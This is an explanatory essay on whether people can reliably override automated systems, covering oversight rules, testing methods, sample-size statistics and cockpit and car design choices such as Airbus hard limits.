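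These duties do not apply yet. The EU changed the timetable for several high-risk obligations through Regulation 2026/1744 (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026, *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*). The new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone uses such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as machinery and medical devices (National Law Review, July 2026, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*). How the act works in practice also depends on technical standards that are still incomplete.

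Article 14 covers every stage of a correct override, from noticing a problem to stopping the system. However, it relies on people being aware of automation bias, and that awareness may not protect them from it. In the trial in Pakistan described earlier, doctors trained in using AI still scored lower when its advice was wrong. The article also warns against over-reliance but not against wrongly overriding the system, although most of the bail judges who overrode an algorithm made its results worse.

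### Which rules measure people?

| Rule | What an assessor can check | What remains an assumption |
|---|---|---|
| US autopilot rule and guidance | The disconnect control is within reach, and the aircraft recovers after a set delay | Pilots recognise the failure and act within the delay |
| US nuclear credited actions | Crews complete the action in a simulator with time to spare | The real event resembles the rehearsed one |
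| ISO 26262 | The manufacturer has justified the controllability class | Often, the share of drivers who can cope |
| UN Regulation 79 | The force needed at the steering wheel | The driver knows when to use it |
| UN Regulation 157 | The car stops itself if nobody takes over | A driver who does take over will drive safely |
| Directive 3000.09 | The weapon and its operators have gone through realistic tests | The level of judgement is "appropriate" |
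| AI Act, Article 14 | The system has the required features and instructions | Overseers use them well |

Only the nuclear approach routinely requires measurements of human performance before counting on a person to intervene. ISO 26262 allows such evidence but does not always require it, and the directive requires tests but sets no common threshold. Regulation 157 reduces the need for this evidence by requiring the car to be able to cope without the driver. This is not always possible in other settings. An aircraft cannot pull over, and stopping the software does not help a job applicant it has wrongly rejected.

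### Can a duty to oversee make a bad system look safe?

Ben Green, who studies algorithms and public policy at the University of Michigan, argues that requirements for human oversight can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he compared what 41 policies require of people with research on how people use algorithms. He concluded that people are mostly unable to perform the required oversight.

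Green's more serious criticism is that such policies legitimise flawed systems. An agency that wants to use an unreliable algorithm can answer its critics by pointing to the employee who reviews each decision. If the review doesn't work, the public gets the algorithm's errors and a false assurance that someone is catching them. Blame also tends to fall on the reviewer instead of the agency that bought the system or the company that built it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) similarly warns that poorly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to prevent it.

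The argument depends on reviewers failing, but they don't always fail. Hotline workers in Allegheny County caught many of the wrong scores that a faulty tool produced, and a policy that removed the workers would have left those errors in place. Green's evidence is strongest against policies that rely on adding a reviewer alone to solve the problem.

One reply to Green is that a mandate can require evidence that human oversight works, and Green himself proposes something similar. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and provide such evidence for the planned oversight. The public could then review the agency's proposal and reject it. Gaube and colleagues offer a standard for this evidence. They define oversight as effective to the extent that it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, so a stop button that nobody presses in time would not count as effective.

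Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires systems that people can "effectively" oversee. A court or standards body could interpret this as requiring measured results. However, the article then lists abilities that overseers must have, which providers can more easily satisfy with features and instructions. A provider under commercial pressure will probably treat those as sufficient until someone rejects that reading.

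Proof is also harder to get outside a control room. Nuclear crews rehearse a limited set of actions with a known correct outcome, and an observer can time them. A recruiter who overrides a hiring tool may never learn whether the rejected candidate would have done well. The bail study needed near-random assignment of cases to answer a similar question. An agency could insert known errors into a reviewer's work and count how many she catches, but this would not show how well she handles errors that nobody anticipated.

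Requiring an agency to prove that human review works also has little effect unless failure has consequences. If tests show that reviewers miss most of a system's errors, the agency has to improve the system, change the reviewers' task or give up the project.

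## How can testing find the conditions in which override fails?

A person may override a machine well in most conditions and badly in a few, so a test can easily miss the failures. Suppose drivers override badly in 2 per cent of the situations a car will encounter. If engineers test 50 situations picked at random, there is a 36 per cent chance that they test none of the bad ones. Even when they do test a bad one, the driver may override successfully by luck.

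Engineers can do better by narrowing the search before they recruit anyone. They list how intervening or not intervening could cause harm, and calculate the conditions in which a person would no longer have time to prevent it. They then use simulations to find where outcomes change sharply within the remaining conditions, and test people there. These methods come from separate fields, including hazard analysis, control theory and experimental psychology, and engineers often use one without the others.

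### Listing the harmful interventions

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) looks for hazards by treating accidents as failures of control, so it can find them even when every part of a system works as designed. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) describes four steps. A team first decides which losses it wants to prevent. It then draws a diagram showing who or what controls each part of the system and what feedback each controller receives. Next, it looks for control actions that could lead to a loss. Finally, it works out what might cause each of those actions.

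A control action can be unsafe in four ways. To apply the method to override, the team treats the person as one of the controllers and her intervention as a control action. For the driver of an automated car, the list might begin like this:

| Type of unsafe action | Example: the driver's braking |
|---|---|
| Not provided | The car has not detected a stationary lorry, and the driver does not brake |
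| Provided | The car is merging safely, and the driver brakes in front of faster traffic |
| Too early, too late or in the wrong order | The driver brakes when the car can no longer stop in time |
| Too long or too short | The driver eases off the brake while the car is still closing on the lorry |

The first example is a missed override and the second is a wrong one. A tester who recorded only whether the driver braked would wrongly count the last two as successes. On the Lion Air flight, the first officer trimmed in the right direction but too briefly.

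The Department of Defense cites a case in which experts applied STPA to an uncrewed aircraft flown by a neural network, after the mandatory airworthiness and safety processes but before the flight test. They found 50 more safety-critical issues, which led to 49 changes in the test procedures. Some of the issues concerned override. Procedures for handing control between the human and the machine were ambiguous in places, and the manoeuvre meant to make the handover safe might not have been. The count does not show how many of these issues another conventional review would have found. The quality of an STPA also depends on the people who do it, and the method does not estimate how likely each hazard is.

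A related method is to examine each point where information passes between the person and the machine. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, illustrate it with an invented AI system that recommends landing sequences to air traffic controllers. They ask what could go wrong with each message, then trace the causes and effects. For example, a controller might be unable to understand a recommendation in the time she has. If this keeps happening, she may start ignoring the system or accepting its recommendations without understanding them.

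The same fault could therefore cause wrong overrides in one controller and missed overrides in another. Testers who checked for only one of these errors could conclude that the fault was harmless, or choose a remedy that made the other error more common.

### Calculating the physical limit

Some of the hazards on the list will become impossible to prevent once the system reaches certain states. Control engineers call the set of such states a backward reachable set, because they find it by working backwards from the harm. *On Infusing Reachability-Based Safety Assurance within Planning Frameworks for Human-Robot Vehicle Interactions* (Leung, Schmerling and colleagues, 2019) defines this set for an automated car near a human-driven car. A state belongs to the set if the human driver could cause a collision within a given time, whatever the automated car did.

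A forward reachable set contains every state the system could get into within a given time. Planning to avoid all the places another car could reach is simpler but more cautious than using a backward reachable set, since it ignores the automated car's ability to react as the other car moves. Leung and colleagues calculated the backward reachable set in advance and stored it, so their car's controller could look up safe actions 100 times a second. In trials with a full-size car, the controller avoided a collision even when the other car behaved dangerously.

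The automated car in this work can respond almost at once, but a person who has to override a machine cannot. To allow for her delay, let B be the backward reachable set for someone who responds instantly, and let φ(x, s) be the state that the system reaches if it starts at x and the machine stays in control for s seconds. If the person needs τ seconds, the enlarged set is

B(τ) = {x : φ(x, s) is in B for some s between 0 and τ}.

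A state is too late for the operator to override if the machine can take the system past the point of no return before she acts.

For a car approaching a stationary obstacle at speed v, with braking as the only escape, B contains every distance shorter than v²/2a. If the car holds its speed during the delay, B(τ) contains every distance shorter than

vτ + v²/2a.

The car in the earlier braking example needs 56 metres to stop from 30 m/s, so a person who takes 5 seconds to respond must start at least 206 metres away, and one who takes 8 seconds must start at least 296 metres away.

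The limit also depends on what the machine does during the delay. If a fault makes the car accelerate at 2 m/s² for 5 seconds, it covers 175 metres and reaches 40 m/s, then needs another 100 metres to stop. This raises the limit from 206 to 275 metres, although the person's delay is the same. Engineers therefore need a separate calculation for each kind of fault.

Hickert, Li and Wu (2021), in *Cooperation for Scalable Supervision of Autonomy in Mixed Traffic*, used a window of 5 to 8 seconds to decide when a remote supervisor should take control of an automated car joining a motorway. The supervisor takes over if both the merging car and a car on the motorway could reach the merge point within that window. To find out, they calculate how far each car would travel at its maximum acceleration:

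d = vt + ½at².

Suppose the car on the motorway is travelling at 30 m/s and can accelerate at 2 m/s². It could cover 175 metres in 5 seconds or 304 metres in 8. The longer window gives the supervisor more time, but she also has to attend to more merges that would have gone smoothly without her.

This is a forward calculation, so it is simpler and more cautious than a backward reachable set. It also assumes that supervisors need no more than 5 to 8 seconds. Hickert and colleagues took that figure from earlier research, which found it in "at least one setting", and they acknowledge that the safety of their system still depends on human performance. For another control room, engineers should replace the figure with a high percentile of the times its own supervisors need, including delays in the video and control links.

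The calculated point of no return is only as accurate as the model used to calculate it. A model of the 737 MAX that treated the trim wheel as always usable would have put that point much too late. The computing time for exact calculations also grows exponentially with the number of variables. Sampling possible paths takes less computing but can miss some of the conditions in which override fails.

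### Searching for sharp changes

Outside the enlarged set, a person who responds within τ seconds has enough time, but her success still depends on the traffic, the visibility, her other tasks and how the machine fails. Five such variables with 20 values each make 3.2 million combinations, which is too many to test with people and often too many to simulate in detail.

Finding the boundary between success and failure is easy if only one variable matters and the outcome is repeatable. Suppose a simulated car crashes with 4 seconds of warning and stops safely with 8. Engineers try 6 seconds, then 5 or 7 depending on the result, and keep halving the interval. Ten runs locate the boundary to within 0.004 seconds, which would take about 1,000 evenly spaced runs. *Epsilon-Neighborhood Decision-Boundary Governed Estimation (EDGE) of 2D Black Box Classifier Functions* (2025) applies a similar idea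 to two variables, and its method needed fewer runs than a grid on three test problems. *Efficient Exploration of Autonomous Driving System Safety Boundaries* uses a technique for tracing outlines in images to trace the boundary between safe driving and collisions.

With more variables, testers need adaptive sampling, in which the results so far determine where to test next. *Search-Based Testing Methods for Evaluating the Resilience of Autonomous Unmanned Underwater Vehicles* (Mullins, Stankiewicz and Huntley, 2019) describes a tool that does this for robot submarines. Engineers choose which conditions to vary and how to score each mission. The tool runs some simulations, fits a simple model to the scores, and uses it to choose new conditions where the scores seem to vary a lot and it has done few runs. Afterwards, it picks out pairs of neighbouring conditions with different outcomes. In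 one example, a slight shift in one obstacle's position closed a narrow channel and made the difference between a collision and a safe decision to turn back.

The Department of Defense recommends this approach, which it calls "automated outlier search and boundary testing". Outlier search looks for results far from the usual pattern. Boundary testing looks for conditions in which the output of a model of the autonomous system changes rapidly, so that testers can concentrate expensive real-world trials on those conditions. The approach requires models and simulations that represent the real system well enough.

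The resulting map shows where the machine performs well or badly, which may be very different from where a person can override it. A car's camera might often miss a white lorry against a bright sky that an attentive driver can easily see, so the driver may be able to override reliably in conditions where the machine is poor. On an empty motorway at night, the machine may rarely fail, but the driver may be too drowsy to respond when it does. A boundary search covers override only if the simulation includes a person whose behaviour is based on measurements of real people.

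Such measurements are scarce in the military setting. The Department of Defense says in its guidebook that its models and measures of human-machine teams are "not yet comprehensive or mature". The guidebook also excludes automation that only assists with tasks in human-operated systems. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) proposes that testers declare the range of conditions an AI agent should handle and then measure how much of that range their tests have covered, but it does not address whether people can supervise the agent.

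Including people in the tests also blurs the boundary between success and failure, because their takeover times vary. Under the earlier assumption of lognormal takeover times with a median of 2.5 seconds, 10 per cent of drivers respond in time when given 1.3 seconds, and 90 per cent when given 4.7 seconds. Repeated runs that allow 3 seconds will therefore give different results.

Mullins and colleagues found that this kind of noise weakens adaptive sampling. They tested their method on artificial problems where they could widen the uncertain zone around the boundary. The method beat evenly spread sampling when the zone was narrow, but its advantage shrank as the zone widened. Eventually the method spread its runs over the whole space because there was no clear boundary left to find.

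Their remedy was to score runs on a continuous scale as well as pass or fail. As noise in the submarine's navigation increased, boundaries based on pass or fail became no better than chance at separating outcomes, while boundaries based on distances stayed useful. For an override test, this suggests recording how close the car came to a collision or how many seconds remained when the driver braked, since two drivers who both avoid a crash may have had very different margins.

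Engineers should also avoid putting all their runs near the suspected boundary. *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (2026) found that concentrating samples near the edges of a reachable set improved estimates only when there were enough samples to cover the rest. With few samples, it could make them worse. Simulated drivers increase this risk because they fail only in ways that their programmers have included. For example, they will not confuse one autopilot mode with another unless someone has modelled that mistake. Engineers should therefore reserve some trials with real people for conditions that appeared safe in simulation.

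### Testing people on both errors

The search gives engineers a short list of conditions in which to test people. They must run most of these tests in a simulator, because injecting a dangerous fault into a car on a public road would be reckless. According to the Department of Defense, a good test interface lets testers alter sensor readings, inject software faults and create unexpected events, although these artificial events may not capture the complexity of the real world.

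Some trials need a machine that is doing something surprising but correct. If every unusual event is a fault, a participant can get a perfect score by grabbing the wheel whenever anything happens. A trial of an automated car might use four kinds of event:

| Event | What the car does | Best response |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious fault | Drifts out of its lane on a clear road | Override |
| Silent fault | Fails to slow for a stationary lorry | Override |
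| Surprising correct action | Brakes for a child whom a parked van hides from the driver | Let it continue |
| Routine action | Slows with the traffic | Let it continue |

In a test, faults and correct but surprising actions should look alike at first. If the car brakes gently for real hazards and sharply when it has a fault, participants may learn to tell the two apart by the braking alone.

A simulator also helps engineers identify wrong overrides, which is hard to do on real roads. They can save the state of the simulation when the driver intervenes, then run it again from that point with the automation still in control. If the car stops safely in the rerun, the intervention was unnecessary. This result is reliable only if the other simulated road users respond realistically.

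### What to measure

The two basic measures are the missed-override rate and the wrong-override rate:

missed-override rate = faults that nobody corrected in time / all faults requiring an override

wrong-override rate = correct actions that someone opposed / all correct actions tested

Each rate has its own denominator, because combining the two kinds of event would let testers improve the overall score by including many easy, routine actions. For the same reason, testers need separate wrong-override rates for routine and surprising actions.

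Testers should report percentiles of takeover time, not only the mean, and include people who never responded. Suppose 100 drivers are each tested in a car that fails to detect a lorry. Eighty brake in time, eight brake too late and 12 never brake, so the missed-override rate is 20 per cent. The 90th percentile of takeover time is "no response", because only 88 drivers responded. If the testers dropped the 12 who never braked, the 90th percentile might be only 4 seconds.

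The last measure is what happens after the takeover, since a driver can brake promptly and still lose control or cause another crash. Testers can record any collision, the smallest time-to-collision and how long the driver took to steer steadily again. For each failure, they should also try to establish whether the driver failed to notice the problem, misunderstood it, decided not to act or acted badly. They can freeze a simulation after the critical event and ask the participant what is around her and what she expects to happen next. Freezing it before the event would warn her that something was coming.

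### How many people are enough?

A trial in which nobody fails can look more convincing than it is. If each person independently has probability p of succeeding, the probability that all n people succeed is pⁿ. A conventional lower limit, at 95 per cent confidence, is the value of p for which this would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

pⁿ = 0.05, so p = 0.05^(1/n).

If all 20 people in a test succeed, this shows only that the true success rate is probably at least 86 per cent. With a true rate of 90 per cent, all 20 would succeed in 12 per cent of such tests.

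Rearranging the formula gives the number of people who must all succeed to demonstrate a chosen rate.

| Success rate to demonstrate | People needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| 86% | 20 |
| 90% | 29 |
| 95% | 59 |
| 99% | 299 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 |

Car makers have often treated 20 valid trials per scenario as a basic check of controllability. The *Code of Practice for the Design and Evaluation of ADAS* (2009), from RESPONSE 3, a European industry project on driver assistance, includes methods for evaluating whether drivers can control a situation. A perfect score from 20 drivers is useful evidence, but by itself it does not quite establish the 90 per cent needed for ISO 26262's class C2. It falls far short of the 99 per cent needed for C1, so a manufacturer that claims C1 after such a trial is relying mainly on other evidence or on judgement.

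AustriaTech's *Code of Practice* (2022), for tests of automated vehicles in Austria, says that preliminary tests must demonstrate that the operator can override the automation "at any time". Engineers can demonstrate that the controls always disconnect the automation, but no practical number of trials could show that a person will always use them in time.

Even a design that meets the target can easily fail such a strict test. If the true success rate is 99.9 per cent, there is a 26 per cent chance that at least one of 299 people will fail. If testers recruit 473 people instead, one person can fail and the test can still demonstrate a 99 per cent success rate. Testers must choose the sample size and the permitted number of failures before the trial, because adding people after a failure until the result looks acceptable would make the stated confidence false.

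The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent. Thirty people who each face 10 faults produce 300 results, but someone who misses one fault is more likely to miss another. If the correlation between one person's results is 0.3, the trial contains about as much information as

300 / (1 + 9 × 0.3) ≈ 81

independent results.

Testing 299 people in each of 12 conditions would take 3,588 participants. The earlier steps make this more manageable by showing which conditions need a large trial. Testers can run small trials in many conditions and then recruit new participants for the worst ones. They also need new participants to confirm any condition that looked safe, because a small trial can miss failures. If the true success rate were 90 per cent in each of 50 conditions, and 20 people were tested in each, about six conditions would show no failures by chance.

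### Why people do better in tests

Volunteers in a study of automated driving expect something to happen, so they probably respond to a takeover request faster than ordinary owners would. The difference may be much greater when the automation fails without warning, because an ordinary owner may not be watching at all.

Tests also make faults far too common. A participant who encounters six faults in an hour soon learns not to trust the machine, so a short trial with many faults would not reveal the complacency that took about 20 minutes to appear in the gauge-monitoring experiments.

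The best remedy is to give each participant only one unexpected fault, after a long and uneventful period, and tell her beforehand that the study is about something else, such as comfort. Testers must tell her the truth afterwards, and an ethics committee should approve the deception. To measure wrong overrides as well, testers can randomly assign each participant either a fault or a correct but surprising action by the automation. This design is expensive, since 299 people driving for 45 minutes each would occupy a simulator for 224 hours and produce one result per person. It also cannot show how the same person would behave in different conditions, which requires a separate study with repeated events.

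A trial with a single fault cannot reproduce months of experience with a reliable machine. Testers can recruit people who already use similar automation, or bring the same participants back for several uneventful sessions before the fault. In some jobs they can hide tests in ordinary work. Airport security software, for example, sometimes adds a picture of a weapon to the X-ray of a real bag to check whether the screener notices. These artificial threats are much more common than real ones, so even this method probably overstates how often screeners would catch a real weapon.

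Test pilots and company drivers are poor substitutes for ordinary operators. They know how the system works, often know which failures engineers are worried about, and are paid to be alert. Test pilots can still help establish whether a recovery is physically possible, but their success does not show that airline pilots will recognise the need for it.

Participants should come from the people who will use the system, including the least experienced, and some should be tired or busy. The *Code of Practice for the Development of Automated Driving Functions* (2021), from the European project L3Pilot, covers customer trials and differences between users. A representative sample can still contain too few people from a small, vulnerable group. If 5 per cent of owners are over 80, a sample of 100 will include about five of them, so testers may need to recruit more and report that group's results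 separately.

Simulators also lack some of the fear and physical force of a real emergency. A participant knows she cannot die, which may make her calmer but also less careful than she would be in the air or on the road. Missing forces can bias the results in either direction. A pilot in a fixed simulator cannot feel a sudden pitch and may take longer to notice it. But if the control column is too light, she may recover from a dive when she couldn't in the aircraft.

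Engineers can use a simulator to reproduce the control forces measured in the real vehicle, including those in unusual states. They can then repeat some scenarios on a test track with a backup system ready to take control. Any difference between drivers' responses on the track and in the simulator gives a rough correction for scenarios that are too dangerous to repeat. But nobody can safely check that correction in the worst emergencies, where it matters most. UN Regulation 171 on driver assistance has separate annexes on physical tests and on judging the credibility of virtual ones.

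A simulator can be realistic in every physical respect and still leave out the event that confuses people. Boeing's tests of MCAS, for example, omitted the false sensor reading. Engineers should simulate a fault at its source and let all its consequences appear, instead of reproducing only the effect they want to study.

### Monitoring after release

No trial can reproduce years of ordinary use, so manufacturers and operators have to keep measuring after release. They should record dangerous moments in which nobody intervened as well as takeovers, because a log that starts only when a driver takes over leaves out missed overrides. Engineers can then replay a sample of both kinds of event in simulation to estimate the two error rates and compare them with the trial results.

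Larwood and colleagues suggest watching for unusual patterns in how often operators accept a machine's recommendations. A controller who has accepted 500 in a row may have stopped checking them, or the recommendations may all have been good, so the pattern is a reason to investigate but does not measure error.

Monitoring can detect a change much sooner than it can establish a very low error rate. Suppose trials suggested that drivers miss 1 per cent of the faults that require an override, and the fleet has 300 such faults a month. The manufacturer should expect about three misses a month. If the miss rate stayed the same, eight or more would occur in only about 1 per cent of months, so a month with that many would be good evidence that drivers or conditions had changed. This works only if the manufacturer can find the faults that nobody corrected.

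A software update can move the machine's performance boundary, and drivers may keep behaving as though it hadn't moved. After an update, engineers should repeat the search and at least some of the trials with people. They can use data from the earlier version to decide where to look first.

### A worked map

Engineers can summarise the results in a map of the conditions they tested. The map below plots time budget against operator workload for an imaginary automated vehicle, using illustrative numbers. The first figure in each cell is the missed-override rate, and the second is the rate at which operators wrongly override correct but surprising actions. Bold cells mark the override-impaired region, defined here as more than 5 per cent missed overrides or more than 10 per cent wrong ones.

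| Workload | 3 seconds | 5 seconds | 8 seconds | 12 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | **22% / 14%** | 4% / 8% | 1% / 8% | **1% / 12%** |
| Medium | **37% / 16%** | **10% / 9%** | 3% / 6% | 2% / 7% |
| High | **64% / 18%** | **28% / 9%** | **11% / 4%** | **7% / 3%** |

The missed-override rates assume lognormal takeover times with a log standard deviation of 0.5 and medians of 2, 2.5 and 3.5 seconds for low, medium and high workload. They also assume that 1, 2 and 6 per cent of operators never respond. For medium workload and a 5-second budget, 8.3 per cent of those who respond are too late, so the total is

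0.02 + 0.98 × 0.083 ≈ 0.10.

The wrong-override rates are assumed, not measured. They are high at 3 seconds because operators act before they understand what the vehicle is doing. At low workload, they rise again at 12 seconds, on the assumption that an operator with little else to do has more time to interfere with a manoeuvre that puzzles her.

At medium workload, increasing the time budget from 5 to 8 seconds takes the vehicle out of the region. At low workload, increasing it from 8 to 12 seconds would put the vehicle back in. At high workload, no amount of extra time would bring missed overrides below 5 per cent, because 6 per cent of operators never respond. Engineers would have to reduce the workload, find a better way to get the operator's attention, or enable the vehicle to reach safety without her.

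## Which designs make override work, and when should the machine have the last word?

In the last section's map, the operators of the imaginary vehicle kept missing overrides at high workload, however much time they had. More time helps an operator who is slow, but not one who isn't watching, has misread the machine or has decided to switch off a protection. These failures need different remedies, and for some the best may be to let the machine act first.

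### When people respond too late

An earlier takeover request helps only if the machine can predict that it will reach its limit. A car's map may show roadworks 20 seconds ahead, but the car cannot give that much notice when another vehicle suddenly cuts in. Liang and colleagues therefore intended their adaptive rule, which adds a buffer to the driver's predicted takeover time, mainly for situations that are not urgent. In an emergency, they argue, the car should alert the driver or take evasive action at once.

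A car can also split its warning into a notice to prepare and a later request to take control. In one experiment that Liang and colleagues cite, drivers preferred a 7-second interval between the two. With a 9-second interval, they gave more attention to their other task.

### When nobody is watching

Driver monitoring is meant to restore attention before anything goes wrong, so its value depends on which behavior is classed as inattention. In the San Antonio crash, Ford's software reset its inattention count after even the driver's briefest glances at the road.

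AttenD, an algorithm by the Swedish researchers Kircher and Ahlström, instead gives the driver a 2-second store of attention that drains while she looks away and refills gradually when she looks back. A driver who alternated glances of 1 to 1.6 seconds at a screen with glances of about 0.13 seconds at the road would empty the store in 2 to 3 seconds. A stricter count of time spent looking away also produces more warnings to drivers who are checking something they need to see.

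Drivers also learn what a monitor responds to. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body funded by insurers, followed 14 people who drove a Tesla with Autopilot for more than 12,000 miles. After the first week, they were much less likely to leave a reminder unanswered until the warnings escalated. They may have become more attentive, or only learned to nudge the steering wheel in time. To find out which, a manufacturer should measure whether drivers notice hazards rather than how quickly they silence a reminder.

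### When people misread the machine

A display of the machine's limits can help people know when to be ready to take over. Helldin and colleagues (2013) had 59 people drive a simulated automated car in snow and showed some of them an estimate of the car's ability to keep driving itself. Drivers who saw the estimate took over faster when they needed to, but they also spent more time looking away from the road. Looking away is sensible if the display is accurate, but dangerous if it overstates the car's ability, as it may when the camera has failed to detect something.

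Practice can prepare people for failures that no display indicates, if it is not too predictable. Casner, Geven and Williams (2013) gave 18 airline pilots emergencies such as stalls in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots handled the emergencies well when they were presented as in routine training, but less well when they came unexpectedly. In a later experiment by Landman and colleagues (2018), pilots who had trained with varied and unpredictable scenarios coped better with a surprise than pilots who had practised the same skills in a predictable order. That experiment had only 20 pilots. It also tested them soon after the training, so it does not show how long the benefit lasts.

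### When someone wants to switch a protection off

A confirmation step makes a person pause before she disables a protection or overrules an automatic stop. If the step is only a box to click, she will soon click it without thinking. A 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode between 49 and 96 per cent of computerised drug-safety alerts, depending on the study.

Stronger barriers prevent more overrides, but they also block people who are right to override. Strom and colleagues (2010) tested one in a randomised trial with 1,981 clinicians. When a doctor ordered two drugs that interact dangerously, an alert all but blocked the order. Doctors gave up the order after 57 per cent of these alerts, compared with 14 per cent in the control group. But the researchers ended the trial early because the barrier had delayed treatment that four patients needed.

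A confirmation step works better if it makes the person check the fact her decision depends on. The engineers at the Smiler roller coaster would probably have answered "yes" to the prompt "Are you sure the track is clear?" To confirm the location of all five trains, they would have had to find the one on the track. This check takes longer, so it suits a stopped ride better than a diving aircraft.

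### Sharing the controls

A person and a machine can also steer together through the same wheel or stick. Engineers call this haptic shared control, because each senses the other's force. A motor pushes the wheel towards the angle the machine has calculated, so the driver feels where the car is about to go. If she disagrees, she can push harder without having to find a button or wait for a handover.

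In a simple version, the motor's torque is proportional to the disagreement:

T = k × (θ − θₘ)

where θ is the wheel's actual angle, θₘ is the angle the machine has calculated, and k is the stiffness of the guidance. Suppose k is 0.5 newton-metres per degree and the wheel has a radius of 0.19 metres. To hold the wheel 10 degrees from the machine's angle, the driver has to apply 5 newton-metres, or about 26 newtons at the rim. At 19 degrees she would reach the 50 newtons that UN Regulation 79 allows, so the designer has to cap the motor's torque there. A lower k makes the machine easier to overpower, but also makes its intention harder to feel.

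*Shared Control Between Pilots and Autopilots* (Eraslan, Yildiz and Annaswamy, 2020) describes a variant that adjusts the machine's authority according to how tightly the person grips the control. The paper contrasts these designs with systems that change the steering command directly, without moving the wheel. With those systems, the driver feels no opposing force and can override the machine only by disengaging it.

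Shared control keeps the driver involved in steering, but she may still come to depend on the guidance. Petermeijer, Abbink and de Winter (2015) found in a simulator that continuous guidance improved lane-keeping, but that drivers used to strong guidance steered worse when it suddenly stopped. Shared control also offers no protection against someone determined to push the wrong way, as the captain did against the stick pusher on the Colgan flight.

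### Handing over before the machine runs out of room

An autopilot that compensates for a fault until it reaches its limit may hand over an aircraft that is already almost out of control. This happened to a China Airlines Boeing 747 over the Pacific in 1985. After an engine lost power, the autopilot kept the wings nearly level by turning the control wheel almost as far as it could. When the captain disconnected the autopilot, the aircraft rolled over and fell about 30,000 feet.

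Eraslan and colleagues propose using the autopilot's remaining capacity to decide when the pilot should take over. For a control surface with command u and limit u(max), the remaining capacity is

c = 1 − |u| / u(max).

An autopilot using three quarters of the elevator's travel has a quarter left. Researchers simulated a fault that made the controls much less effective, and used a model of how pilots perceive this remaining capacity as it shrinks to calculate when a pilot would recognise the problem. They then asked 15 people, one of them a pilot, to take over with a joystick when an alert sounded, testing each person with three different alert times.

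| Alert | Delay after the fault | Tracking error | Rise in error around the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0 s | 354 | 82 |
| Based on remaining capacity | 1.1 s | 348 | 26 |
| Late | 5.5 s | 383 | 216 |

Tracking error measures how far the aircraft strayed from its commanded path. The last column compares the 10 seconds after the fault with the 10 seconds before it. Lower is better in both columns. The autopilot alone had a tracking error of 478.

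The capacity-based alert gave the smoothest transfer, but its tracking error was not clearly different from that of the immediate alert. In a test of a milder fault with only three people, the capacity-based alert came after 6.2 seconds and the transfer was no smoother than with the other alerts.

This is encouraging evidence against late handovers, but weaker evidence for measuring capacity. The participants had trained for the task, expected the alert and knew how to respond. They also did not have to judge the remaining capacity themselves. The autopilot they outperformed had fixed settings, so it could not adapt to the fault. Eraslan and colleagues also tested an arrangement without a handover, in which an adaptive autopilot keeps flying and the person gives it an estimate of the fault's severity.

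### Airbus limits and Boeing resistance

All these designs let the person win if she insists. Aircraft makers have disagreed for decades about whether she always should.

Since the A320 of 1988, Airbus's fly-by-wire airliners have had hard limits. In normal operation, the computers prevent a pilot from banking an A320 beyond 67 degrees, pulling more than 2.5 times the force of gravity or raising the nose until the wing stalls, however far she moves the sidestick. Boeing's 777 has soft limits, which a pilot can exceed by applying enough force to the controls. The control wheel pushes back if the pilot banks beyond 35 degrees, and raising the nose takes more force as the aircraft approaches a stall.

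Airbus's argument is strongest in an emergency that leaves no time for careful flying. A pilot who suddenly sees a mountain ahead can pull the sidestick all the way back, and the computers will hold the aircraft close to the steepest climb the wing can sustain. In an aircraft without hard limits, she has to find that angle herself, while frightened, and may stall if she pulls too far.

Boeing argues that designers cannot foresee every emergency, so the pilot may need a maneuver the limits forbid. The crew of the China Airlines 747 pulled about 5 times the force of gravity to get out of their dive, which damaged the aircraft, but they landed it. A limit of 2.5 times gravity might have left them too little height to recover. Airbus's defenders can reply that hard limits would probably have stopped the aircraft from rolling over in the first place.

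The 2009 ditching of a US Airways A320 in the Hudson River, which all 155 people on board survived, supports both sides of the argument. The flight computers let the captain fly very slowly and pull back on the sidestick without fear of a stall. But in the last seconds they also reduced his nose-up commands, so the aircraft hit the water harder than it might have.

Hard limits also depend on good data. On Qantas flight 72, false data triggered a protection that wasn't needed. On Air France flight 447 in 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors over the Atlantic. Without reliable airspeed data, the computers disconnected the autopilot and dropped the protection against stalling. The pilot flying pulled the nose up and the aircraft stalled, killing all 228 people on board. A crew can therefore lose a protection in the kind of confusing situation where they would want it.

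Accident rates do not settle the dispute, because the two makers' aircraft also differ in age, routes, operators and training. The philosophies are less opposed in practice than in principle. Airbus's computers drop the limits when the data are unreliable, and some Airbus aircraft have an autopilot that flies TCAS advisories unless the pilot disconnects it. Boeing gave the 737 MAX a function that pilots could not reliably overpower with the control column.

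### When a human decision would come too late

In *Situation-Adaptive Autonomy for Time-Critical Takeoff Decisions* (2000), Toshiyuki Inagaki, a Japanese researcher on human-machine systems, argued that the situation should determine whether the pilot or the machine has the last word, and that the machine should sometimes decide without the pilot's consent.

His example is an engine failure during take-off. Before each flight, the crew calculate a decision speed, called V1. If an engine fails below V1, they can still stop on the runway. Above it, they should normally continue, because the aircraft can climb on its remaining engines but may not be able to stop.

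Suppose V1 is 140 knots (72 m/s), the aircraft is gaining 3 knots a second, and an engine fails at 137 knots. The pilot has 1 second to recognise the failure, decide and start to brake. If she takes 2 seconds and then brakes at 3 m/s², the aircraft needs about 110 metres more runway than if she had started braking at V1.

Pilots do sometimes reject a take-off too late. The FAA's *Takeoff Safety Training Aid* examined 74 accidents and incidents from 1959 to 1990 in which an aircraft ran off the runway after a rejected take-off. In more than half, the crew began stopping above V1. This sample overstates how often crews make this mistake because it leaves out those who stopped safely.

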